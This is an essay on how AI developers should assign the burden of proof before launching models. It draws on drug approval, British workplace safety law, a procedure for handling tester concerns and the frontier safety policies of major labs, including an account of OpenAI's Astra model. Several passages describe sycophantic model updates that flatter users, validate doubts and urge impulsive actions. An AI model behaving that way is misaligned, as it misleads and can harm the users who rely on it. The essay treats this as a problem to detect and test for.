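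### Drug approval in the United States

American drug law puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to launch a drug, but only came to do so after two disasters. In 1937 a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed 107 people. Its maker had not tested it for toxicity, and the only law it had broken governed which products could be called elixirs. A 1938 law then required companies to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. But the company could still launch by default if the FDA didn't reject the application within 60 days.

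UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes how Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used that law. In 1960, when she had been in the job for a month, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping aid already available in more than 20 countries. Kelsey wanted clinical data but found testimonials in the application. In February 1961 she read a doctor's letter about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug. That May she told Merrell that "the burden of proof that the drug is safe" lay with the applicant, and she asked for evidence that it did not harm a fetus.

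Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide harmed fetuses. If she had needed it to block the drug, Merrell would have been selling thalidomide to pregnant women while she looked. She rejected the application four times for insufficient data, and Merrell withdrew the application after reports of birth defects arrived from Europe and Australia. Worldwide, about 8,000 children were born with missing or malformed limbs. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, ten of them linked to pills that Merrell had given to 1,267 doctors for an "investigational" trial. A company that requires strong proof of safety before a launch but none before an A/B test can likewise expose people to a harmful model through the test.

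Since 1962, companies have had to prove that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe, and get FDA approval before selling it. The current regulation, eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA*, lets the agency refuse an application simply because there is "insufficient information" to determine whether the drug is safe for its labelled use. On the night before Challenger's last launch, by contrast, insufficient information counted in favour of going ahead.

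The main drawback is that false holds keep good drugs from patients, some of whom die waiting. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from the free-market foundation FEE, argues that the FDA is too careful because newspapers write about the victims of bad drugs, while those who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard".

Under the FDA's usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be for different diseases, using American data on the death and disability each one causes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment, it was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, which is stricter than the actual rule. These results support the complaint that the FDA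 is too cautious for some diseases and contradict it for others. The manufacturer would carry the burden of proof in every case, but the strength of evidence required would depend on the disease.

AP (2026) reported in February that the FDA would by default require one rigorous study for a new drug, instead of the two it had long asked for. The agency had already approved about 60 percent of first-of-a-kind drugs in the previous five years on the basis of one study. In June it published a draft of the new policy, in which it asks for a single strong trial plus confirmatory evidence from other sources.

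Requiring a second trial screens out more useless drugs but also rejects more working ones. For a rough calculation, suppose one in ten candidate drugs works, and a trial detects a working drug 80 percent of the time. With one trial and no other evidence, 22 percent of the drugs that pass would be useless. With two trials, fewer than 1 percent would be, but the FDA would turn away 36 percent of the working drugs instead of 20 percent. The draft seems to account for the risk of relying on one trial, since it warns that the 2.5 percent level may be too lax for a drug that was already unlikely to work.

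The manufacturer still formally has to prove effectiveness, but Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. An AI developer could accidentally shift the burden in the same way if it treated a standard set of evaluations as normally sufficient, because anyone who wanted one more test would then have to argue for it.

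Drug approval is in some ways a poor model for routine chat updates. A drug stays the same for decades, so years of trials can be worthwhile, whereas a chat model may change every few months. Kelsey also worked for the government, and when a Merrell executive complained about her to her boss, he backed her. His agency wasn't selling thalidomide, whereas an AI tester's boss usually works for the company that wants to launch the model.

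### Workplace safety in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 splits the burden of proof. In a prosecution, the state must first prove beyond reasonable doubt that an employer exposed people to a risk. The employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. *Proving the offence*, guidance from the national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, says the employer need prove this only on the balance of probabilities.

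The leading case began in January 2003, when a worker, Shaun Riley, died after the dumper truck he was driving overturned on a ramp. His employer, Chargot, argued that the prosecution had to identify exactly what the company had done wrong, but the House of Lords disagreed. According to SHP's *Lords’ ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008), Lord Hope thought that the facts speak for themselves when someone has been hurt. He said that if nobody has been hurt, the prosecution must prove in what respects the employer fell short, not just assert that a risk existed.

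Someone who objects before a launch is always in that second position. By analogy, saying "the model feels off" would not shift the burden, but producing six conversations with the same fault probably would. The objector would not have to show how many users the fault will harm.

The employer bears the second half of the burden for a good reason. When an MP asked the government to move it back to the prosecution, the minister refused, saying that employers would already have considered what precautions were practicable because the Act required them to (Hansard, 1975). The launch side is in a similar position. If it has thought about sycophancy, it can explain what it did about it, and if it hasn't, the company should want to know before Monday.

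"Reasonably practicable" also gives a standard. Under HSE principles, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE has no formula for "grossly disproportionate", but as a rough starting point, its nuclear inspectors expect employers to take precautions that cost up to three times their benefit where workers are at risk, and up to ten times where the public faces a high risk.

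Suppose an update has a 1 percent chance of a defect, *H* is 3*B*, and a decisive test would cause a delay that loses 0.05*B*. The test would prevent an expected 0.03*B* of harm, so a company that weighed the two equally would skip it. With a multiple of three, the company would have to run the test, because three times the expected harm is 0.09*B*, which is more than the loss from delay.

Deaths at work have fallen a long way under the Act. An official review, *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (Löfstedt, 2011), gives 651 in 1974 and 171 in 2010/11, and HSE (2026) reports 126 in 2025/26. It is uncertain how much of this fall is due to the Act, and nobody can say how much is due to the burden of proof in particular. Löfstedt found little peer-reviewed research on the direct effect of legislation. Part of the fall came from people moving out of dangerous industries, but that explained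 only 24 percent of the drop in the fatal injury rate over the decade before the review. In one survey, almost 70 percent of businesses named legal obligations among their main reasons for managing health and safety.

A government exercise in 2005 put the administrative cost of health and safety law at more than £2 billion a year. Estimates of what workplace accidents and illness cost the country run up to £20 billion a year. Löfstedt thought the law was broadly sound but found that many firms went far beyond it. They wrote long documents about every risk and sometimes did less to control the serious ones. In April 2011 the holiday company Butlins banned bumping on its dodgems, though no law required it. If the side arguing for a launch has to show it did everything reasonable, it will be similarly tempted to produce long documents that nobody reads.

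Elliott and Appleby, a consultant and a solicitor, blame much of the excess on vague wording. The Act doesn't define "reasonably practicable", and senior judges have disagreed about whether the disproportion must be gross. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by writing down its multiple or threshold before any launch is under discussion.

The Act operates mostly after the event. An employer doesn't need permission to start work, so it meets its burden of proof in court, sometimes years after somebody has died. A company that splits the burden the same way for its launches has to add a hold, or the launch side will be answering the tester's concern while people are already using the model.

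### Objections to putting the burden on the launch side

Nobody can prove that a model is free of all risk, and neither precedent requires such proof. The FDA considers whether a drug is safe for its labelled use, and a British employer has to show only that doing more was probably not reasonable. A threshold of 25 percent also falls far short of certainty. The difficulty of proving safety is a much stronger objection to putting the burden on the company when the risks are gravest, because the threshold may be far below 1 percent and no existing test can show that a model meets it. Shifting the burden to the objector would hide that risk without reducing it. The company can instead refuse to launch, or accept a higher risk and say so.

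Delay also harms people, and the formula counts that harm in *B*. For most chat updates, a few days' wait does users little harm. But an update may improve safety. The ChatGPT model that OpenAI released on 3 October 2025 handled emotional reliance far better than the August version. If a tester had objected to its tone, delaying the release would have left vulnerable users with the worse model. In such a case *B* is large, and the threshold should rise.

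**Precaution can count against every option.** Under strong versions of the precautionary principle, people should not take an action until someone has shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that these versions forbid both regulating and failing to regulate, because both create risks. Löfstedt gives the example of railway speed restrictions introduced after a fatal crash at Hatfield. They were meant to prevent another crash, but they led more commuters to travel by car, which is more dangerous.

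Sunstein's argument works against a company that examines only the new model. Such a company would hold an update until someone proved it safe, while the old model, which nobody had proved safe either, kept serving millions of people. The formula avoids this problem if *B* and *H* both measure the difference between launching and holding. Comparing the new model with the current one also avoids it. But the argument doesn't show that the burden should go to the objector, because launching also has unproven risks and one side still has to lose when the evidence is inconclusive.

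People will object for tactical reasons. A manager whose own project is competing for the same engineers could claim to have a grave concern about someone else's launch. If each delay loses 5 percent of a sound update's benefit, 20 such concerns in a row would use up all of it. Requiring some evidence first and keeping a record of whose concerns turned out to be right both make this harder. On the earlier figures, if a tester who flags half of all sound models flags an update, the chance of a defect is only 11 percent, so with a threshold of 25 percent the update goes out.

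People who want to launch also use pressure tactics. Merrell's executive sent Kelsey letters, telephoned her, visited her and told her boss that her letter was "somewhat libelous". A rule that makes it hard to object will mainly discourage the people with the least power in the company, who have often spent the most time with the model.

If a competitor is about to release something just as dangerous, holding our model prevents less harm. If half the harm would happen anyway, *H* falls from 20*B* to 10*B* and the threshold rises from 4.8 to 9.1 percent. For the threshold to reach 25 percent, 85 percent of the harm would have to happen even if we held ours. That might be true of a hacking skill that several models share. It is much less plausible for flattery, because another company's sycophantic chatbot flatters our users only if they switch to it.

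People who make this argument also tend to apply it only to the harm. If the rival's model would also supply half the benefit, *B* falls by half along with *H*, and the threshold doesn't change. The company would still lose money and market share, but it should not count avoiding those losses as a benefit to users. Since every developer can reason the same way, the objection is perhaps a better argument for a common rule than for a weak one.

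### Who should carry the burden for advanced AI

Several recent proposals, mostly about catastrophic risks, would put the burden of proof on AI developers, but they differ over who would judge the proof. *Taking control* (2023) would have governments prohibit development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer provided positive evidence of safety. It criticises developers' own scaling policies for reversing the burden, because these policies allow dangerous development to continue until the risks have already appeared. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks only that developers commit to not deploying future generations of systems until a safety case has passed internal review.

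*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the duty to demonstrate safety could also benefit developers, by encouraging them to release models in phases and compete to demonstrate safety best. Experience in the North Sea oil industry gives this some support. Zotov, in *Safety Cases*, cites an estimate that operators, who had to make a safety case after the Piper Alpha disaster, avoided accidents that would have cost them more than twice what they spent on the work.

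The policy analyst Adam Thierer has long defended the opposite approach, which he calls permissionless innovation. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies by default, and anyone who wants to stop one should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He expects society to learn from use and correct mistakes as they appear. Critics of putting the burden of proof on developers can also quote *Taking control*, which admits that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. If developers cannot meet the burden, critics can fairly ask its supporters to defend it as a ban.

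Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone could correct the mistake in time. Learning from use is often the better policy when the worst outcome is a model that flatters users for a week before the company rolls it back. In such cases, the company can release ordinary updates until somebody raises a credible concern. But if the worst outcome is a weapon design that thousands of people have downloaded, nobody can correct the mistake, and Thierer's argument is much weaker. His position and that of *Taking control* are each reasonable for some launches but hard to defend as a rule for all of them.

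Who judges the evidence may matter as much as who bears the burden of proof. Kelsey could insist on evidence because she didn't answer to Merrell. Inside an AI company, the launch side could formally bear the burden and still meet it very easily if the person judging the evidence also has a target for daily users.

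## Handling a concern from first report to closed record

People rarely raise concerns about a launch in a form that anyone can test, and typically say something like "it feels off." A company needs a way to get from that remark to a decision without making the person who said it do all the work. One workable procedure has six steps.

1. The objector reports what she saw and what she fears, and attaches any conversations she has saved. If she can, she names a result that would change her mind.
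2. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date replies within a day. If the report is too thin to investigate, that person helps her fill the gaps.
3. The launch side investigates. It puts one person in charge, with staff and a deadline, and agrees on a test with the objector before anyone sees a result.
4. The model waits until the investigation has produced an answer.
5. The decision-maker applies the rule and the threshold that the company fixed before this launch came up, and writes down the decision, the estimated chance of a serious defect and the reasons. The objector can add a dissent.
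6. A few months later, someone who had no part in the decision adds what happened.

The objector's report has to meet only a burden of production, so she doesn't have to show that harm is likely or suggest a remedy. The launch side investigates because it has the data and the staff. If she had to investigate, the company might end up like NASA, which, before the Challenger launch, asked Boisjoly to quantify a concern he had no means of quantifying.

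The launch side would like to see the concern dismissed, which could bias the test. The objector therefore has a say in choosing the test, and the people who judge the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them. But the objector shouldn't have a veto, so if the two sides can't agree on a test, the decision-maker picks one and records the disagreement.

The wait in step 4 assumes that a credible concern shifts the burden of proof to those who want to launch. A company that makes the objector prove harm can still use the other steps, but it has to finish them before the release date, or the model will be released during the investigation.

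### Turning "it feels off" into a comparison

Suppose our tester reports that Monday's update flatters people. She and the investigator collect 200 prompts. Half resemble the ones that worried her, in which a user describes a weak plan, and half come from ordinary use. The current model and the candidate each answer all of them. Reviewers see each pair of answers side by side, unlabelled and in random order, and must pick the more flattering one. If the models are equally flattering, reviewers should pick the candidate's answer about half the time.

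They pick it in 130 pairs, or 65 percent. The 95 percent interval is approximately

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.65 ± 0.066,

or about 58 to 72 percent. Even the low end is well above 50, so chance is a poor explanation. The tester has noticed a real difference.

The result doesn't show that the difference is harmful or even large. If the candidate merely began every answer with "Great question!", reviewers might pick it in all 200 pairs, and no user would be worse off. The interval is also too narrow if many of the prompts are nearly identical. If one person judged every pair, the result mostly reflects that person's taste.

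The result can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Suppose the reviewers picked the candidate in 78 of the 100 pairs about weak plans but in only 52 of the 100 ordinary pairs. Someone who tested only ordinary prompts would have reported that the tester's concern was unfounded.

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of prompts can greatly affect the result when language models compare pairs of other models on coding problems. In one match judged on behalf of a beginner, a model won 3 percent of comparisons on the original prompts and 77 percent after the researchers rewrote the prompts for that user. It won 6 percent when the rewrite wasn't tailored to the user. So the launch side shouldn't choose the prompts alone, and neither should the objector, who could pick the few that support her case.

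Reviewers can next check the same 400 answers for faults worse than flattery. OpenAI wrote that its April 2025 update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Reviewers can count the answers that do any of these or endorse a plainly bad plan. If they find 24 among the candidate's 200 answers and 10 among the current model's, the rates are 12 and 5 percent, and the gap of 7 points has an interval of roughly 2 to 12. This is a fault in itself, and the experiments on sycophancy give some reason to expect it to affect people, though it doesn't prove that anybody will come to harm. If the counts are 11 and 10, the candidate is probably only more flattering, and the launch side has gone a long way towards answering the concern.

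The decision-maker now has to estimate the chance of a serious defect from this result. On the invented figures used earlier, that chance was 39 percent after the tester's flag. Suppose nine in ten defective models would do this badly in the blind comparison, and so would two in ten models without a serious defect, because a harmlessly warmer model also sounds more flattering. The result then raises the chance to about 74 percent. If the model had not done this badly, the chance would have fallen to 7.5 percent.

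The entry in the record can be short:

> A tester reported excessive praise from the candidate model and attached six conversations. In a blind comparison, the candidate was more flattering in 130 of 200 pairs. In a second test, it gave 24 harmful answers, against 10 for the comparison model. The launch is on hold because the estimated chance of a serious defect is 75 percent, above the 25 percent threshold. The training team will reduce the weight on user ratings and repeat both tests. The product lead disagrees with the hold and thinks most of the 24 answers are harmless.

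### When a tester's judgment deserves weight

Sometimes the test is inconclusive, or nobody can think of a good one, and the decision-maker has to judge how far to trust the tester.

Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how often intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuition works. They spent several years looking for their disagreement and found less of it than they expected. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they conclude that intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

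Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Political experts, by contrast, did no better than newspaper readers at long-term forecasts, probably because nobody can learn to make such forecasts accurately.

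Kahneman and Klein found that people feel sure of their intuitions whether or not there is any skill behind them. A chair therefore judges poorly if he gives a tester more weight because she sounds certain, or dismisses her because she can't explain herself. It is more useful to interview her the way the researchers interviewed the nurses, asking which reply first made her uneasy and what she would have expected a good model to write there.

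Many studies have also found that simple formulas do as well as experts or better. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of statistical rules. The rules were more accurate in almost every case. A later review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules were more accurate in 63, the experts in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

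Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians judged from test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a formula to imitate each clinician, and on new patients the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves.

Kahneman and Klein point out that a formula needs a set of similar past cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that don't change much. Few of these exist for new models, so a company can't simply replace its testers with a formula. But it can make their judgments more consistent, as a formula would, by having them score every candidate model on the same list of qualities, separately and before they discuss it.

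Model testers meet the two conditions for only some judgments. They are well placed to tell that a candidate behaves differently from the last model, because they can see its responses and check a suspicion by typing another prompt. Judging whether the difference will hurt users is much harder. The harm may take months to appear, and a tester who worked on all five major updates to GPT-4o had only five outcomes to learn from. If users enjoy flattery, they will also give good ratings to a model she rightly distrusted, and she may learn to ignore her own unease.

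So a decision-maker should usually take a tester's word that something has changed, and treat her forecast of harm as a reason to investigate.

Testers could get better feedback by predicting test results. Before the blind comparison, our tester might give an 80 percent chance that reviewers will pick the candidate in more than 60 percent of pairs. She finds out within days whether she was right, even if the company never releases the model. Such predictions are often scored with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. She scores 0.04 if she is right and 0.64 if she is wrong, while answering 50 percent always scores 0.25. If she makes ten predictions at 80 percent and eight come true, her average is 0.16, which suggests skill. If only five come true, her average is 0.34, which is worse than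 if she had answered 50 percent each time.

### Whether a demand for proof keeps people silent

This process can't help if the tester never reports the concern. The best direct evidence that demands for proof can silence people comes from hospitals. Martin, Aveling and colleagues (2018), in *Making soft intelligence hard*, interviewed 165 people at three academic hospitals in two countries, 57 of them leaders or senior managers. The leaders wanted to hear concerns and typically told staff to use formal channels, such as incident reports. But staff feared having to turn a suspicion into documented facts, and they feared what an official process might do to a colleague. Some concerns never reached the managers, especially those based on a feeling. Two trainee doctors who both thought a senior doctor was drunk spent about three days discussing what to do before they told anyone in charge.

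The researchers relied on interviews, so they couldn't check what people had done. Many of the concerns were also about colleagues, and a tester who criticises a model doesn't threaten anyone's career in the same way, though the people who built it may take it personally.

Surveys provide less clear evidence for the same conclusion. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used four studies to examine beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate, such as the belief that nobody should raise an issue without proof or a clear solution. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams. Those who held such beliefs more strongly than their teammates were more likely to report staying silent, with a coefficient of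 0.55 for silence out of fear and 0.43 for silence out of resignation.

Those are substantial effects, but they belong to a combined score for five beliefs. The belief about proof was not among the three that were consistent within teams, so the survey can't show how much it matters by itself. *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* (Starbuck, 2016) examined it separately among 1,032 employees of an investment firm. The belief predicted how often employees said they spoke up, but by itself it didn't predict how often their supervisors said they did. Perhaps supervisors don't notice what people keep to themselves, or perhaps the belief mainly affects how people describe themselves.

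There is also good evidence against making reports too easy. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017), in *Whistle-Blower Protection*, ran a laboratory game in which an employer could misbehave, an employee could report it and a prosecutor could investigate. Unproductive employees risked dismissal. When any report protected an employee's job, employees made more true reports and more false ones, prosecutors responded to them less, and misbehaviour didn't fall as the theory had predicted. When only reports confirmed by an investigation gave protection, employees made far fewer false reports and prosecutors made better decisions.

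Flagging a model doesn't normally save anyone's job, and a tester who is wrong usually believes what she says. But honest false alarms also use up investigators' attention, so the experiment is still a fair warning. Even under its stricter rule, the prosecutor had to find the facts, and employees didn't have to prove anything before they reported. A company can likewise listen to everyone who raises a concern and have investigators establish the facts.

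Martin and colleagues suggest gathering concerns separately from acting on them. A tester could tell a trusted colleague that a model bothers her without setting off a formal investigation, and they could decide together whether to look further. But the interviews also showed that where people got used to settling problems informally, they sometimes came to tolerate behaviour that they shouldn't have. *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, a 2026 study from Romania, examined 12 safety episodes, of which 10 stayed outside the formal incident systems. Staff usually corrected near misses on the spot, but the hospital as a whole didn't learn about them. The colleague who hears a concern should therefore at least record that it exists, without a name if necessary.

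The same study found that staff could more easily challenge a risk when a protocol covered it, because an interruption then looked like normal practice rather than criticism. Klein's premortem method can bring some of this effect to a launch meeting. The team imagines that the launch has been a disaster, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. Each person then reads out a reason, starting with the leader. A tester can raise a vague worry without interrupting anyone, because the chair has asked to hear it.

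No method is sure to work. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* notes disappointing results from programmes that encourage staff to speak up, and attributes this partly to confusion about the programmes' aims.

### Keeping a record that can test the rule

For each concern, the record should show whether the company held back the model or overruled the objector, and whether the concern proved correct. After enough launches, these entries can show whether the company is applying the threshold it chose.

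Suppose a company has received 40 serious concerns, each about a different model. It held back 10 of the models and launched 30, and six of the 30 turned out to have the fault the objector feared. If the company launches only when the chance of the fault is below 5 percent, it should expect at most one or two faulty models among the 30. Six or more would happen by luck only about once in 300 times. Either its estimates are too optimistic or it isn't following its own rule. With a threshold of 25 percent, six faulty models would not be surprising.

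The record is much less informative about the models that the company held. Imagine that we could see the truth about all 40:

| Decision | Fault was real | Fault was not real | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched (30) | 6 | 24 | Six false launches |
| Held (10) | 4 | 6 | Usually nothing |

The company has made six false launches and six false holds, but it sees only the false launches. It will probably become more cautious. If it had instead held 20 of the 40 models, including seven of the ten with a real fault, it would have made three false launches and 13 false holds. That would have halved the mistakes it sees but raised the total from 12 to 16.

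The stricter policy could still be better. If a false launch does three times as much damage as a false hold, total damage falls from 24 units to 22, but if it does only twice as much, total damage rises from 18 to 19. The company can't tell which policy is better from the visible mistakes alone.

A company can find some of its false holds by finishing the investigation after it decides to hold a launch. If the blind comparison shows no difference and the company later releases the same model without trouble, the hold was probably unnecessary. The company should record that, along with the length of the delay and what users missed in the meantime. Some false launches also go undetected if nobody complains.

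IoIC (2026) argues that an empty reporting channel is informative only to the extent that a real problem would probably have produced a report. In the earlier example, a careful tester's silence lowered the chance of a defect from 9.7 to 4.6 percent. If she voices only half of her worries, her silence lowers it only to 7.4 percent. A busy channel doesn't prove that people are holding little back either, because the same person can raise one concern and suppress another. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* describes an analysis of 162 papers in which speaking up and staying silent were only weakly related, with a correlation of −0.15.

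Hindsight distorts reviews of both the decision to overrule a concern and the decision to raise one. After a harmful launch, the people who overruled a vague warning look reckless. But a company that launches 50 models, each with a 4 percent risk of going wrong, should expect two to go wrong even if every decision was sound. The objector looks like a nuisance when a launch goes well, even though a concern with a 30 percent chance of being right is worth raising despite usually being wrong.

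A decision to hold a launch tends to look right in hindsight. Investigators who search a model for two weeks will almost always find some fault, and people may then treat that fault as the reason for the hold. The reviewer should ask whether the investigators found the fault the objector described, or one serious enough to have justified a hold by itself.

The decision-maker has to write down the probability and the reasons before anyone knows the outcome, so that the reviewer can judge the decision on what people knew at the time. The reviewer can use outcomes only across groups of decisions, to check whether the estimated probabilities were about right.

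### How the procedure goes wrong

The steps can turn into paperwork, with every concern getting a form marked "reviewed, acceptable risk" and no investigation changing a decision. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA's booster manager, Mulloy, placed a launch constraint, or formal hold, on the shuttle's boosters in July 1985 after NASA found erosion of a secondary seal. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Senior officials above him didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. A company can guard against this by sending any second waiver of the same concern to someone more senior, and by not letting whoever is responsible for the schedule grant waivers.

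A tester can also make her flags worthless by writing "something feels wrong" about every candidate. The company can ask her which of this month's candidates worries her most and what she expects a test to find. It shouldn't demand proof, because that might silence the careful testers too.

A deadline can let the launch side win by doing nothing, even though it is supposed to carry the burden of proof. If the investigator has until Monday at nine to answer a concern and her manager moves her to an outage on Friday, the automatic release can go ahead with the concern unanswered. To prevent this, the release system should require the decision-maker's approval whenever a concern is open. To limit objectors as well, the decision-maker should decide once the launch side has run the agreed test, even if the objector has since thought of another test she would like.

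Finally, managers may punish people for using the procedure, perhaps without meaning to. NC State's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025) describes a field study and an experiment in which leaders tended to see employees who challenged them as more threatening and to empower them less. A tester whose concern delays a launch may not get access to the next candidate until the day before its release. The record can reveal this if it includes when each tester first got access to each model.

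## What developers' launch rules require, and how they worked for GPT-6.1 Astra

The largest AI developers have written down what they must show about a short list of extreme dangers before they launch a model. OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's are in its Frontier Safety Framework.

All three policies work in two steps. Staff test whether a model has a dangerous level of some capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If it does, the company needs adequate safeguards before it releases the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, notes that such policies also set conditions for halting deployment if the safeguards fall short.

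| Policy | Main risks it lists | What the company must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Senior leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (rewritten in February 2026, amended since) | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment in high-stakes settings | How large the remaining risk is and why, in regular risk reports | Company leadership, with outside review of some reports |
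| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research | A safety case that the risk is acceptable | A governance body such as the company's AGI Safety Council |

In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company complies with new laws. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

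Once a company has found a dangerous capability, those who want to launch the model clearly have the burden of proof. It is less clear who has it before then, and a company that never finds one doesn't have to show that its safeguards work.

### How good the safeguards have to be

At OpenAI, staff first compile the results of automated tests in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study or expert red-teaming. If the model has crossed the "High" threshold, staff write a second report, on the safeguards. It should list each way severe harm could occur, the safeguard against it, how well the safeguard works, what risk remains and where the evidence is weak.

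The group can recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient. Otherwise it can ask for more evaluation, more safeguards or a more limited release. At this stage, an inconclusive result delays the launch unless senior leadership rejects the group's advice.

But OpenAI doesn't say how unlikely severe harm must be to satisfy "sufficiently minimize". It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose a model could contribute to an attack that kills 5,000 people. At a chance of 1 in 100, the expected loss is 50 lives, and at 1 in 100,000 it is one-twentieth of a life. A member of the advisory group could call either chance sufficiently small without breaking a rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, also says it is very unclear what level of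 assurance would be enough.

Under the framework, the advisory group should also keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible for a company with many launches, but it puts a small burden on the people who are supposed to be judging the launch side's case. A member who wants a long delay has to explain why a milder measure wouldn't be enough.

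### When tests can't rule a danger out

After a capability test, experts may still think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The model then launches with ordinary safeguards if someone has to prove it is dangerous, but needs stronger ones if the people who want to launch it have to rule the danger out.

OpenAI has sometimes applied the second rule. It reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against weapons misuse. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" in its tests to give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level.

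OpenAI's rule affected its work on Astra, an upcoming model, in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that further evidence had convinced it that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the extra precautions would have come more than three weeks later.

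OpenAI may not always do this, though. The Frontier Governance Framework gives the practice as an example of past caution but doesn't commit OpenAI to repeating it. Under the Preparedness Framework, if the automated tests stay below their warning levels, the advisory group may conclude that the model has not reached the threshold. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways of drawing out its abilities. A member of the group could use that to argue for more tests.

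Astra also exposed a gap in the rules. Under the 2025 framework, once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, and expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company acknowledged that the framework was outdated and began rewriting it. OpenAI was therefore deciding what the launch side had to show during the same weeks that the launch side was preparing its case. The new standard may well be good, but people who set a standard while a particular model is waiting to launch know which standard would allow it.

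### Concerns that are not on the list

The tester from the launch meeting, who thinks the update flatters people, would get little help from any of these policies.

OpenAI tracks a capability under the Preparedness Framework only if it could lead to harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with older tools) and either immediate or irremediable. Flattery would probably fail at least two of these criteria. Human flatterers existed long before 2021, the year OpenAI suggests as a baseline for older tools, and a company can usually withdraw a flattering model before most of the harm is done. The requirement that a risk be measurable is hardest on someone who objects to a model's flattery. The requirement is reasonable, because nobody can enforce a threshold without a test, but it excludes every concern that has no test yet. OpenAI can study such a risk under a second group,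 called Research Categories.

The framework wouldn't normally cover her update. It applies to frontier models and to changes that could plausibly cross a threshold, and it covers an incremental update only if the model has become unexpectedly more capable. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model more agreeable but no more able to build a weapon.

Under OpenAI's framework, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation on capabilities and safeguards. They can also report possible violations, which the company promises to investigate. But a model can flatter people without violating the framework, so a tester who objects to flattery would have to rely on OpenAI's separate 2025 promise to block launches based on qualitative signals.

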